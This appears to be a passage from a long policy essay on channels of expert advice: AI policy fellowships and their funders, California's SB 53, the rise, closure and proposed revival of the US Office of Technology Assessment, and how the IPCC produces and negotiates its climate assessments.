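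Newsom signed SB 53 although it applies only to the most advanced models, the same feature he had objected to in his earlier veto message. This suggests that the outcome depended on how much the bill demanded and who opposed it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* credits the working group only with helping to lay the groundwork.

The working group probably made agreement easier. Li had opposed SB 1047, so her name on the report reassured people who shared her objections. Newsom had asked for the advice and would have looked foolish rejecting a bill built on it. His office also worked on the text. In the signing announcement (Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". But the group was not a boundary organization in Guston's sense, because it existed to write one report for the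 governor who convened it and was not accountable to legislators.

### Specialists on loan

Fellowships put experts inside government offices, as the UK's AI taskforce did, but an outside organization chooses them and often pays their salaries. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run the best-known US scheme since 1973. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed technologists with members of Congress since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, set up in 2022, concentrates on AI and biosecurity. A 1970 US law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of people working in federal offices.

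Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon had more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks by October 2023. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan to license AI developers, so the fellow is another possible source of that idea.

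Nobody has tested fellowships the way Crowley tested brief meetings, and doing so would be hard because offices and fellows choose each other. The evidence of their effect is therefore mostly about access. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that its AI fellow had worked largely on provisions of a law on semiconductors and research, and that the committee had since hired the fellow permanently, which kept the fellow's knowledge in government after the outside money ended.

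The article mainly criticized the source of Horizon's funding. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. The foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and had a senior official on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic. Raji feared that advisers from this network would turn Congress away from present harms such as biased systems and towards licences that only the richest companies could obtain. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest.

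Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct anyone to a particular office. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had no active role in selecting or placing fellows. He argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Both men also pointed out that other organizations pay for fellows in Congress. The senators' offices answered that their own staff supervised the fellows.

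These replies answer some of the criticism. Politico did not identify any sentence in a bill that a fellow wrote to please the foundation, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing, which does not fit a simple story of a foundation working for the companies. The claim about screening is weaker, because a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed "ideological diversity".

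The harder problem is that sources can look independent even when they share a funder. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organized the one-sentence statement on extinction, and $5.5 million to the RAND Corporation for work on AI risk. It supplied almost all the money for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A senator could have heard similar concerns from a fellow, a RAND witness and the Center for AI Safety's statement, and taken them as three independent confirmations. The foundation may have funded people who already held those views, but it still influenced which views had people paid to explain them in Washington. A senator who did not know about the funding could not take that into account.

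### What an intermediary adds

An intermediary chooses which experts an official meets, which can improve the advice or narrow it. Bednarek and colleagues want boundary spanners to look for contradictory evidence early, so that it does not overturn a decision later. Staff of the programme in Congress found it quicker to approach the researchers most likely to take part, and Guillot-Wright and Oliver thought this might have reduced diversity somewhat. An official working on AI would need to ask an intermediary who else it had considered.

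An organization helps most clearly with timing, because few researchers can follow a legislature's calendar. The Brazilian mayors heard about reminder letters weeks before they took office, when they had few policies of their own to defend. The California report came out in June 2025, early enough for Wiener to amend a bill that the legislature passed in September.

Bednarek and colleagues suggest that lasting relationships help a policy process absorb new evidence through a change of government, but they offer this as a proposition from experience, not a finding. Legislators seem to want such continuity. Those interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* unanimously named independent research agencies, such as the state's programme for analysing health insurance bills, as the most useful and feasible way to bring more evidence into their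 work.

An intermediary also has a reputation to lose, which gives it a reason to check what its experts tell officials, but the check works only if the expert is speaking for the organization. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, sent several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said the plan had not been final. The staff may well have trusted it more because Alstott worked at RAND, even though RAND had not endorsed it.

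## Why did the Office of Technology Assessment win trust and still close?

The US Congress once had a research agency much like the ones California's legislators asked for. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened in 1974, published about 750 reports and papers, and earned a reputation for neutrality with many members of both parties, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

### Advice that did not come from the president

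In the 1960s, the congressional committees that voted on space, weapons and research relied for technical advice on the executive branch, which was also asking them for funding. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that the expert witnesses were often the same scientists who had devised a programme and would spend its budget. The case for independent advice grew stronger when Richard Garwin and others publicly contradicted the White House over the supersonic airliner and missile defence. According to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, the wish for advice independent of the president was the main reason Congress created the office.

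Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on science, originally wanted a more ambitious body that would watch new technologies and warn Congress early about their side effects, especially on the environment. Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that no committee could trace all the effects of a technology, even a past one, and that charging polluters a fee would work better. Critics in industry called the plan "technology arrestment". Daddario and his allies responded by talking less about managing technology and more about giving Congress information.

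Members of Congress also worried about who would control the office. Daddario's bill gave it an 11-person board: two senators, two representatives, four members of the public chosen by the president, the office's director, and the heads of Congress's audit agency and its research service. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would in effect control seven of the 11 votes. The House accepted his amendment to fill the board with members of Congress, which kept the president out but also removed the only outside experts who would have had a vote. It then passed the bill by 256 to 118, with Democrats voting 180 to 39 in favor and Republicans splitting 76 to 79. President Nixon signed it in October 1972.

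### How the office worked

The final law put six senators and six representatives on the board, split equally between the parties in each chamber. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss them early. An advisory council of ten eminent outsiders and two agency heads commented on the work when the board asked. Only the chair of a congressional committee, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. An ordinary member who wanted a study had to persuade a chair.

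Congress capped the staff at 143 for the office's last decade, so the office hired contractors and relied on advisory panels of experts and representatives of affected groups who disagreed with one another. The office was an honest broker in Pielke's terms, because its reports described several policy options and the probable consequences of each but recommended none. It also tried to stay out of arguments about values, as someone who wrote a monograph on its design explains in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*.

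The office's first study was less cautious. Senator Edward Kennedy chaired both the board and a Senate subcommittee on health, where drug manufacturers and government experts had contradicted each other about generic drugs. He asked OTA to settle the argument. The advisory council was supposed to comment on proposals first, but its next meeting was a month away. At a board meeting on 6 February 1974, Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay ridiculous, and Daddario, by then the office's director, agreed to go ahead without the council. A panel of medical scientists reviewed the evidence, and OTA published *Drug Bioequivalence* that July.

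The panel concluded that federal standards did not guarantee that two versions of a drug would act the same way in the body, and it called for an official list of interchangeable products. The Food and Drug Administration published its first list in 1980, although by then states also wanted one so that pharmacists could substitute cheaper drugs. The study took about five months from request to publication and made a clear recommendation, whereas later assessments often took 18 months or more and recommended nothing.

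### The crisis of 1977 and the repair

The board's even split did not keep party politics out. Board members placed their own aides on the office's staff, and critics accused Kennedy of trying to make a longtime assistant, Ellis Mottur, the next director, though Mottur withdrew. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by the end of 1977 Daddario had resigned, a *New York Times* columnist had charged that Kennedy was taking over the agency, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and Congress had cut the budget.

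The second director, Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware, tried to revive Daddario's original idea. He drew up his own list of subjects, sought more freedom from the board, and left after about a year. Kunkle says many insiders saw the next appointment as the office's last chance.

John Gibbons, a physicist from Tennessee, took over the office in 1979 and ran it for 14 years. The board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. Gibbons ended the office's cost overruns and surveyed congressional committees every year about their needs. He gave politicians less influence over the content of the reports but let them keep choosing the questions.

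The new arrangement faced its hardest test in 1984, when Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote a paper for OTA on President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. Carter thought a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons had three outside analysts review it, and after they praised it, he refused to withdraw it. The administration also accused OTA of revealing military secrets, but the charge did not hold up.

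The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that Gibbons's reviewers had been unsympathetic to missile defence and that some OTA staff wanted to discredit the plan. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records that the same Heritage paper called the office's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. The office survived a dispute much like the one that had helped to end the President's Science Advisory Committee, because it belonged to Congress and Reagan could not abolish it.

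In 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player". Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites a 1991 study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, which found that both parties considered the office credible. Some Republicans never agreed, including Senator Jesse Helms, who said in 1988 that OTA had long ago stopped being an objective scientific group.

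### Why two parties made it neutral

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that an institution's structure affects how its experts behave, and he explains OTA's neutrality by whom it served. Advisers who serve one president are rewarded for helping that president win arguments. OTA served many committees with different aims and a board divided equally between the two parties, so a report that favoured one side risked losing the support of the other. Guston and colleagues describe how the staff negotiated partisan differences within each study and produced results that either party could use.

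The events of 1977 complicate this explanation, because the board already had equal numbers from each party when one energetic senator nearly captured the office. That balance gave the staff a reason to be neutral, but the staff became neutral only after a public scandal, a budget cut and a director who kept board members out of hiring. Bimber's theory better explains why Gibbons's policy lasted than how it began.

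A second difficulty is that both groups the office answered to were politicians. A boundary organization in the strict sense must also answer separately to scientists. OTA's advisory council could have provided that accountability, but the board appointed its public members, decided when to consult them and ignored them on the first study. The council's chair, Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned in 1975 because the board had sidelined the council.

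Scientists had some informal power over the office. It needed them to sit on panels, review drafts and do contract work, and it published most of its reports, so any specialist could expose a bad one. Scientists could damage the office's reputation, but they had no say over its budget, director or subjects. Guston and colleagues offered OTA only as an analogy, saying that the logic of a boundary organization was "akin to" that of the office.

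The office's record is therefore good evidence that answering to rival parties can keep advisers fair to both, but much weaker evidence about answering to both politicians and scientists. A bipartisan board could keep an advisory body on AI fair to Democrats and Republicans while giving AI researchers no way to stop the body from misreading their work.

### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in forty years, after campaigning on a programme of spending cuts called the Contract with America. *Closing OTA* (Blair, 2013) reports that the Contract singled out OTA, by far the smallest of Congress's support agencies. By March 1995, Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the office, planned to end its funding. *On the Edge* (AIP, 1995) reports that the office then had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees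 and issued around 50 publications a year.

Closing OTA saved roughly one dollar in every 70,000 of the $1.5 trillion or so that the federal government spent that year. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, argues that Congress chose the office because it was small and little known, with no constituency to defend it. Republican leaders wanted to show that they could close a whole agency, and powerful interests protected the larger ones. The Harvard Ash Center (2024) likewise calls the saving largely symbolic.

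The board's even split between the parties did not protect the office, because appropriations pass by majority vote. The House did not appoint its board members in 1995, so only the senators were left to oversee the closure. Bimber's earlier theory explains why both parties could trust the office, but neither party depended on it.

Other explanations focus on what the office did wrong. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, said OTA duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that CRS was busy with individual members' requests. The Senate's spending committee said CRS and OTA worked so differently that a merger would harm CRS.

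Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, responded to the argument about duplication by proposing to move OTA into CRS with about 50 fewer staff and a budget of $15 million. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, supported him. The House agreed to move the office's functions, but the Senate committee objected and the transfer never became law. If duplication had been the main concern, Congress could have merged the agencies and kept most of the expertise. Packard himself conceded that OTA had "done a good job".

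Both supporters and opponents complained that the office was slow. Its reviews were so careful that Congress sometimes voted before a report arrived. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, later wrote that late reports might have had intellectual value but did not help the Congress that had paid for them. The office's defenders pointed out that staff also testified, briefed committees and wrote shorter memoranda while a study was under way. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful, which is good evidence of their quality but doesn't show that they helped legislators who had to vote years earlier.

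The accusation of bias had some basis in how the office received its work. Committee chairs made most of the requests, and Democrats had controlled the House throughout the office's existence, so House Republicans were less likely to see their own questions answered. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro complained that OTA's studies followed Kennedy's interests. On missile defence, Holt replied that the office had simply found that the technology would not work as claimed. Richard Sclove made a deeper criticism in a report for the Wilson Center, arguing that even a fair-minded study involves value judgments about what to examine, and that OTA's tone of objectivity hid them.

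Complaints about bias, speed and duplication were years old by 1995, and Democrats had made some of them too. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, passed on colleagues' accusations that OTA duplicated other agencies and that its studies gathered dust in a warehouse. Congress kept funding the office for another 16 years. The complaints gave the new majority reasons to cite for closing OTA, but the closure came when it did because of the election and the search for a symbolic cut.

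The cut probably succeeded because OTA had too few defenders. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group that campaigns for science in policy, concludes that OTA closed because too few members used it. In her view it achieved credibility and legitimacy but never salience. "Never" seems too strong, since committees asked for hundreds of products and the missile-defence paper annoyed the Pentagon precisely because it mattered. But only a few dozen committee chairs could order a study, while all 535 members voted on the budget. Many of the Republicans elected in 1994 had never dealt with the office.

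Neutrality made this worse. After 1984 OTA mostly avoided the kind of fight that had made it famous. Lewis Branscomb, a physicist and policy scholar, warned that an office that avoided controversy risked "becoming invisible". Kunkle, writing just before the closure, argued that the Republicans would abolish the office as meddlesome if it became more assertive. He added that if it only answered questions quickly, as they wanted, it would look just like CRS and they could abolish it as redundant.

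Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House who led the 1995 cuts, later defended the closure, telling the journalist Chris Mooney that his side had kept finding scientists who disagreed with the office. A former Democratic aide to the House science committee recalled that Gingrich wanted members to talk to leading scientists one to one instead. That would suit an expert with good contacts, but a member without scientific training would have to decide which scientists to call, and would have no panel of rival experts to check their answers.

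### What outlived the office

OTA closed at the end of September 1995. Its staff and their knowledge were not preserved, but Congress never repealed the 1972 law. Congress could in principle reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final law left it out. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for $6 million again, noting that earlier funding had passed in committee by voice vote but was dropped from the final package.

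The reports also remain online, hosted by Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists. More than a decade after the last one appeared, Henry Kelly, a former OTA staff member who led the federation, said many were still relevant. Reports on earthquakes are more likely to have stayed relevant than reports on computing.

European parliaments borrowed the idea but gave their offices a stronger link to science than OTA had. France set up a parliamentary office for assessing science and technology in 1983. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology opened in 1989, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. It mainly writes briefings of a few pages, which take much less time than an OTA assessment did. Its board includes scientists and engineers from outside Parliament, as Daddario's proposed board did before the Brooks amendment. The German parliament hires a research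 institute in Karlsruhe to run its office under a renewable contract, so the staff remain part of a scientific institution.

Other technology assessment bodies are also vulnerable to politics. Denmark's Board of Technology became famous for conferences at which ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote the conclusions themselves. This addressed Sclove's complaint that assessment left out the public's values. The Danish parliament stopped funding the board in 2011, and it continued as a non-profit foundation.

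Congress turned to GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, for technology assessments. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a trial assessment, and GAO produced a report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. GAO published only 16 such assessments from 2002 to early 2020, fewer than OTA issued in a typical year. In 2019 GAO created a larger unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff and plans to grow to as many as 140. The unit has since assessed how companies train generative AI and how the technology affects people and the environment.

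The GAO unit was still operating in November 2026. Being part of a large agency makes it harder for Congress to cut on its own, but exposes it to cuts to the whole agency. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but the final law did not include that cut. GAO's main work is still evaluating existing programmes, and the Comptroller General runs it without a bipartisan board of members of Congress. In 2023 four House Democrats who wanted to revive OTA asked colleagues to examine gaps in GAO's scientific support, according to Rep. Mark Takano's *Reps. Takano, Casten, Foster, Beyer Emphasize Need for Broader Technical Competence* (2023).

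### The revival bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 the same four Democrats, Mark Takano, Sean Casten, Bill Foster and Don Beyer, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's task force on AI, joined them as a sponsor. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and report on important new trends, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. Scientists and engineers could join its staff for up to a year while on leave from universities, companies or research groups. The bill did not specify funding.

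AI is central to the sponsors' case, though they also mention fusion energy and biotechnology. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Foster says that AI has made non-partisan technical advice more important than ever for members. Kate Kohn argues in Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) that the present alternative is advice from people with something to sell. Lobbyists for AI companies have been offering draft bills to congressional offices. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Without an independent adviser, an aide would struggle to judge whether anyone could show, before a model's release, that a risk was "imminent".

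The two-week deadline is meant to address the old complaint about slowness. Speed matters more for AI than it did for generic drugs, because companies may release several new models during an 18-month study. But the deadline also brings back Kunkle's trap, because CRS already provides quick answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes the supporters' solution, a fast route for urgent questions alongside longer assessments, with both parties helping to govern the office. It is unclear whether a small staff could keep time for the long studies when members can demand answers in two weeks, and that depends on the missing budget.

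Staff on one-year leave would bring recent knowledge of the most advanced models, which permanent civil servants soon lose. But they would take their contacts and experience with them when they left, and some would return to companies the office had just assessed. The critics of AI fellowships raised the same concern about fellows whose funders had an interest in policy. A core of permanent staff and public rules on conflicts of interest would reduce both problems.

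Goldman supports the revival but thinks the hard part is getting members to use the new office. She expects it to last only if they bring it questions early and then return. If she is right, the number of members' offices that ask for help in the first two years would predict its survival better than praise for its reports. But an office that answers hundreds of individual requests could end up giving each party material to use against the other, a risk that committee chairs at least helped to limit.

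Some people who want Congress to have better advice oppose simply rebuilding OTA. LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* argues that an agency designed in 1972, with reports that often took years, would start at a disadvantage. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, proposed a smaller office under a congressional science adviser, who would help committees hire experts and use what GAO and CRS already produce. One reason was that Congress had declined to reopen OTA for nearly 25 years, so support for it might not last. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* is a draft bill for such an adviser's office. The office would take less political effort to create than a new OTA, but with a single adviser it could depend on that person the way Eisenhower's successors depended on theirs.

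The House bill had only been introduced when Will reported on it on 2 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to start again, as they did after similar bills failed in earlier Congresses.

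## How has the IPCC kept its authority, and at what cost?

The Office of Technology Assessment served one legislature, which closed it with a spending bill. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments, and its reports have been the common reference for climate negotiations since 1990. Volunteer scientists review published climate research for the panel, which does no research of its own, and governments then negotiate a summary with them. Many people who want an international panel on AI take the IPCC as their model.

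### Hansen's testimony and the founding of the panel

James Hansen, a physicist who ran a NASA climate institute, testified to the US Senate's energy committee on 23 June 1988. Washington reached 98°F that day, and much of the country was in drought. Hansen told the senators he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation, and highly confident that greenhouse gases were causing it. He had given the committee a similar warning the previous November, but hardly anyone had noticed. This time the *New York Times* put him on its front page. In polls, the share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 38% in 1981 to 58% in September 1988, though the drought and the heat must have contributed.

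Many climate scientists thought Hansen had gone beyond the evidence, and several said so to the journal *Science* the following year. Hansen also worked for the federal government, and in 1989 the White House budget office changed his written testimony for another Senate hearing to make his conclusions sound less certain. He told the senators about the changes.

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, had been planning an intergovernmental assessment since 1987, so the IPCC was not a response to Hansen. A small international advisory group on greenhouse gases already existed, but the sponsoring organizations had picked its scientists for their expertise, and governments could not instruct them. In a history of the panel's origins, the political scientist Shardul Agrawala found that the United States pressed instead for an assessment that governments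 would run themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department wanted to move towards a treaty, while the Department of Energy doubted the science and distrusted the scientists promoting it. Both sides could accept an assessment run by governments.

Days after Hansen spoke, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, a target that no government had agreed to. Officials hoped to avoid surprises like this. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (Keating, 2026) on the later American withdrawal reports that Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former vice-chair of the IPCC, credits an agreement between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher with making the panel possible. The panel first met in November 1988. That December the UN General Assembly endorsed it and asked for assessments of how large climate change would be, when it would come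 and what "realistic response strategies" there were (Keating, 2026).

Hansen made the subject familiar to millions of people in an afternoon. The IPCC did not publish its first report until 1990, and its conclusion about whether humans had already warmed the planet was more cautious than Hansen's. But governments had agreed to the report, and they used it as the shared starting point for the climate convention they signed in 1992.

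### How a report gets written

The IPCC's three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of cutting emissions. Each follows the same procedure.

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments negotiate and approve it.
2. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. The scientists whom governments have elected to lead the working group choose among the nominees, balancing expertise, region and gender.
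3. The authors write a first draft, and any qualified expert may register to comment on it.
4. The authors revise it, and both experts and governments comment on the second draft.
5. Governments comment on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers, a document of a few dozen pages.
6. Government delegates and authors meet, usually for a week or two, and approve the summary line by line.

IISD's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), by reporters who follow the negotiations, describes the three rounds of review and the line-by-line approval that IPCC reports go through. The 2021 physical science report had 234 authors, who had to answer about 78,000 review comments in writing. Independent review editors check that authors have dealt with the comments properly.

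Governments "accept" each long report as a whole and do not edit its chapters. They approve the summary by consensus, so a delegation's objection can block its wording. The authors can refuse any sentence in the summary that the chapters do not support, and scientists can also decline to volunteer. Guston's dual accountability is easier to see here than it was at the Office of Technology Assessment, where scientists had no formal power.

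The arrangement gives governments many chances to interfere, but it also makes the reports hard for them to disown. Jessica Templeton, who leads IISD's reporting team, told Inside Climate News (*Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*) that the reports' credibility helps policymakers because every member country has vetted them.

### The dispute over one adjective

In November 1995, delegates met in Madrid to approve the summary of the second physical science report. The hardest question was whether human activity was already changing the climate. Ben Santer, an American scientist who had coordinated the chapter on that question, reported that the pattern of warming looked more like the effect of greenhouse gases than like natural variation. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, objected to the conclusion.

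John Houghton, who was chairing the meeting, moved the argument into a small drafting group, where Santer went through the evidence with delegates who had doubts. Santer later recalled that the Saudi delegation, one of the main objectors, sent nobody. The full meeting still had to agree on how to describe the human influence, which the draft had called "appreciable". After delegates had rejected many alternatives, Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, proposed "discernible", and the approved sentence reads: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

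The objectors got a softer word, but the finding stayed in. Their governments had now approved it, so they could not plausibly call it the opinion of a few activists.

The dispute then turned to Santer personally. He had revised the chapter after the meeting to take account of comments, as the IPCC's rules required. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review and held Santer responsible. Forty colleagues co-signed Santer's reply, and the IPCC's leaders confirmed that he had followed the procedure. A scientist without that support would have had to prove this alone. Santer still received a great deal of abuse, and the IPCC added the review editors to its procedure only afterwards.

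Later summaries used firmer words. In 2001 human influence was the "likely" main cause of recent warming, which became "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 governments accepted as "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet, 33 years after Hansen told the Senate much the same. Hansen was right, but a senator in 1988 could not have known that from the testimony alone, because so many of Hansen's colleagues disagreed.

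### Numbers that scientists and negotiators share

The IPCC's influence has also come through boundary objects, which two communities can each use for their own purposes. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* traces several, including climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Climate modellers first used it to compare models. The early assessments gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which Bolin presented to the first conference of the climate convention in 1995. Negotiators came to treat the range as a fact about the planet, and their interest then encouraged scientists to try to narrow it.

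Another object, global warming potential, started from a political need. The United States wanted a treaty to cover all greenhouse gases, so governments needed a way to compare a tonne of methane with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's first report introduced the measure for this purpose. Its values depend heavily on how many years one counts, and the scientists presented three time horizons as options for discussion. Negotiators adopted the measure as if it were exact, and carbon markets now use it to set prices.

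The best-known case is the 2°C limit. The European Union adopted it in 1996, believing it came from the science, and the UN climate talks followed in 2010. Scientists usually regard it as a political choice, and no IPCC report has endorsed a particular limit as the point where climate change becomes dangerous. But the reports increasingly described impacts by degree of warming, which made a temperature limit seem natural. Even small island states and activists who thought 2°C too dangerous argued for another temperature limit, 1.5°C, which the Paris Agreement of 2015 included as a further ambition.

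These objects fail when one side stops accepting them. In 2007 the IPCC published a box giving the cuts rich countries would need to make to stay within 2°C, roughly 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. Countries with very different interests used it in negotiations in Bali. A later analysis by the same scientists added cuts for developing countries. Critics objected that the figures contained judgments about fairness, and the box lost its authority. On Lahn's account, the IPCC does best when it admits that its numbers are partly political. The same would apply to a danger threshold for AI models, which would combine a measurement with a judgment about how much risk is tolerable.

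### An error about glaciers

In 2007 the IPCC's report on impacts described the chance of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high". This was badly wrong. Graham Cogley, a Canadian glaciologist, and colleagues later calculated that the glaciers would have to melt about 25 times faster than they had in the previous four decades.

The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. WWF had taken it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which was based on remarks that the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain later called speculative. At least two reviewers had queried the passage, but it stayed in. When an Indian government paper disagreed with the IPCC about the glaciers in late 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted the mistake and expressed regret. The claim was not in the Summary for Policymakers,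 so governments had not reviewed it line by line.

That March, Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August that the process had worked well overall but the management had not kept up with the size of the job. Over the next two years the IPCC set up an executive committee, adopted a policy on conflicts of interest, tightened its guidance on using sources outside scientific journals, and wrote a protocol for handling possible errors in published reports. It also limited future chairs to one assessment. Pachauri, who was already in a second term, stayed until 2015.

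The same mistake had done little harm while it was one man's remark in a magazine. Hardly anyone acted on it for years, and nobody had a duty to correct it. It became famous because the IPCC repeated it, and the embarrassment led to new rules that stayed in place after the people responsible had left.

Errors about lone experts can persist longer. Hansen published three scenarios in 1988. The middle one, which he thought the most plausible, turned out too warm, partly because emissions of methane and ozone-depleting gases grew more slowly than he had assumed. In 1998 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who doubted that warming was a serious problem, showed a congressional committee only the highest scenario, as though it were Hansen's main forecast. Hansen could object, but Congress had no procedure for correcting the record.

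An organization's reputation also suffers for what its individual members do. In November 2009, someone stole and published emails by climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, several of whom were IPCC authors. Inquiries cleared the scientists of fraud, but Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that Americans' trust in climate scientists fell between 2008 and 2010, mostly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. The glacier error came to light only weeks after the emails, so its effect on trust can't be separated from theirs.

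### Slow and cautious

The IPCC's physical science reports have come out five to eight years apart. Climate science changes slowly enough that a report can stay useful for most of that time. An AI assessment on the same schedule would describe models that were no longer in use.

The reports may also be too cautious. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in a 2013 paper that climate scientists tend towards "least drama". They compared past projections with what happened and found that scientists had underestimated change more often than they had exaggerated it. Sea level had risen close to the top of the range that the IPCC projected in 2001, and Arctic sea ice was shrinking faster than most models had predicted. The 2007 report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because IPCC scientists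 could not agree on how to estimate it. Brysse and colleagues mainly blamed scientific culture, in which restraint is valued and a false alarm is treated as worse than a missed danger, so the same bias should affect scientists who work alone. Hansen is an exception. In 2026 his forecasts were still bolder than the IPCC's, and he projected that warming could reach 1.7°C by 2027.

They examined selected cases, not every projection. The glacier error overstated the change, and so did the IPCC's first forecast of global temperature. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, while some of the other seven were too high and some too low. After the team corrected for wrong guesses about emissions, 14 matched. So the bias toward understatement seems real for ice and sea level, where the physics was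 poorly understood, and weak or absent for average temperature. The IPCC has made some allowance for it. In its 2021 report, it warned that it could not rule out a sea level rise of nearly two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, though it had little confidence in the estimate.

Governments are more open about what they want when they approve the summaries. In Berlin in 2014, delegates reviewing the report on cutting emissions removed graphs that grouped countries by income, because some feared the groups would be used against them in negotiations over who should cut most. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that about three-quarters of the text on his subject had been removed, and suggested calling the document a summary *by* policymakers instead of *for* them. The full chapter was still published unchanged, but busy officials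 were less likely to read it than the summary.

Berlin was unusual. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts of recent summaries with the approved versions and found that government review generally made them longer, by 17 to 53%. But the text shrank where the subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree, and those are often the subjects on which policymakers most need a clear answer.

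### The United States leaves

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the IPCC. The IPCC replied that there was nothing to withdraw from formally, because participation is voluntary and open to every UN member, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. A government leaves by no longer taking part, as the United States had already done. In early 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988. NASA ended the contract for the office supporting the working group on emissions and abolished the job of NASA's chief scientist, who co-led that group.

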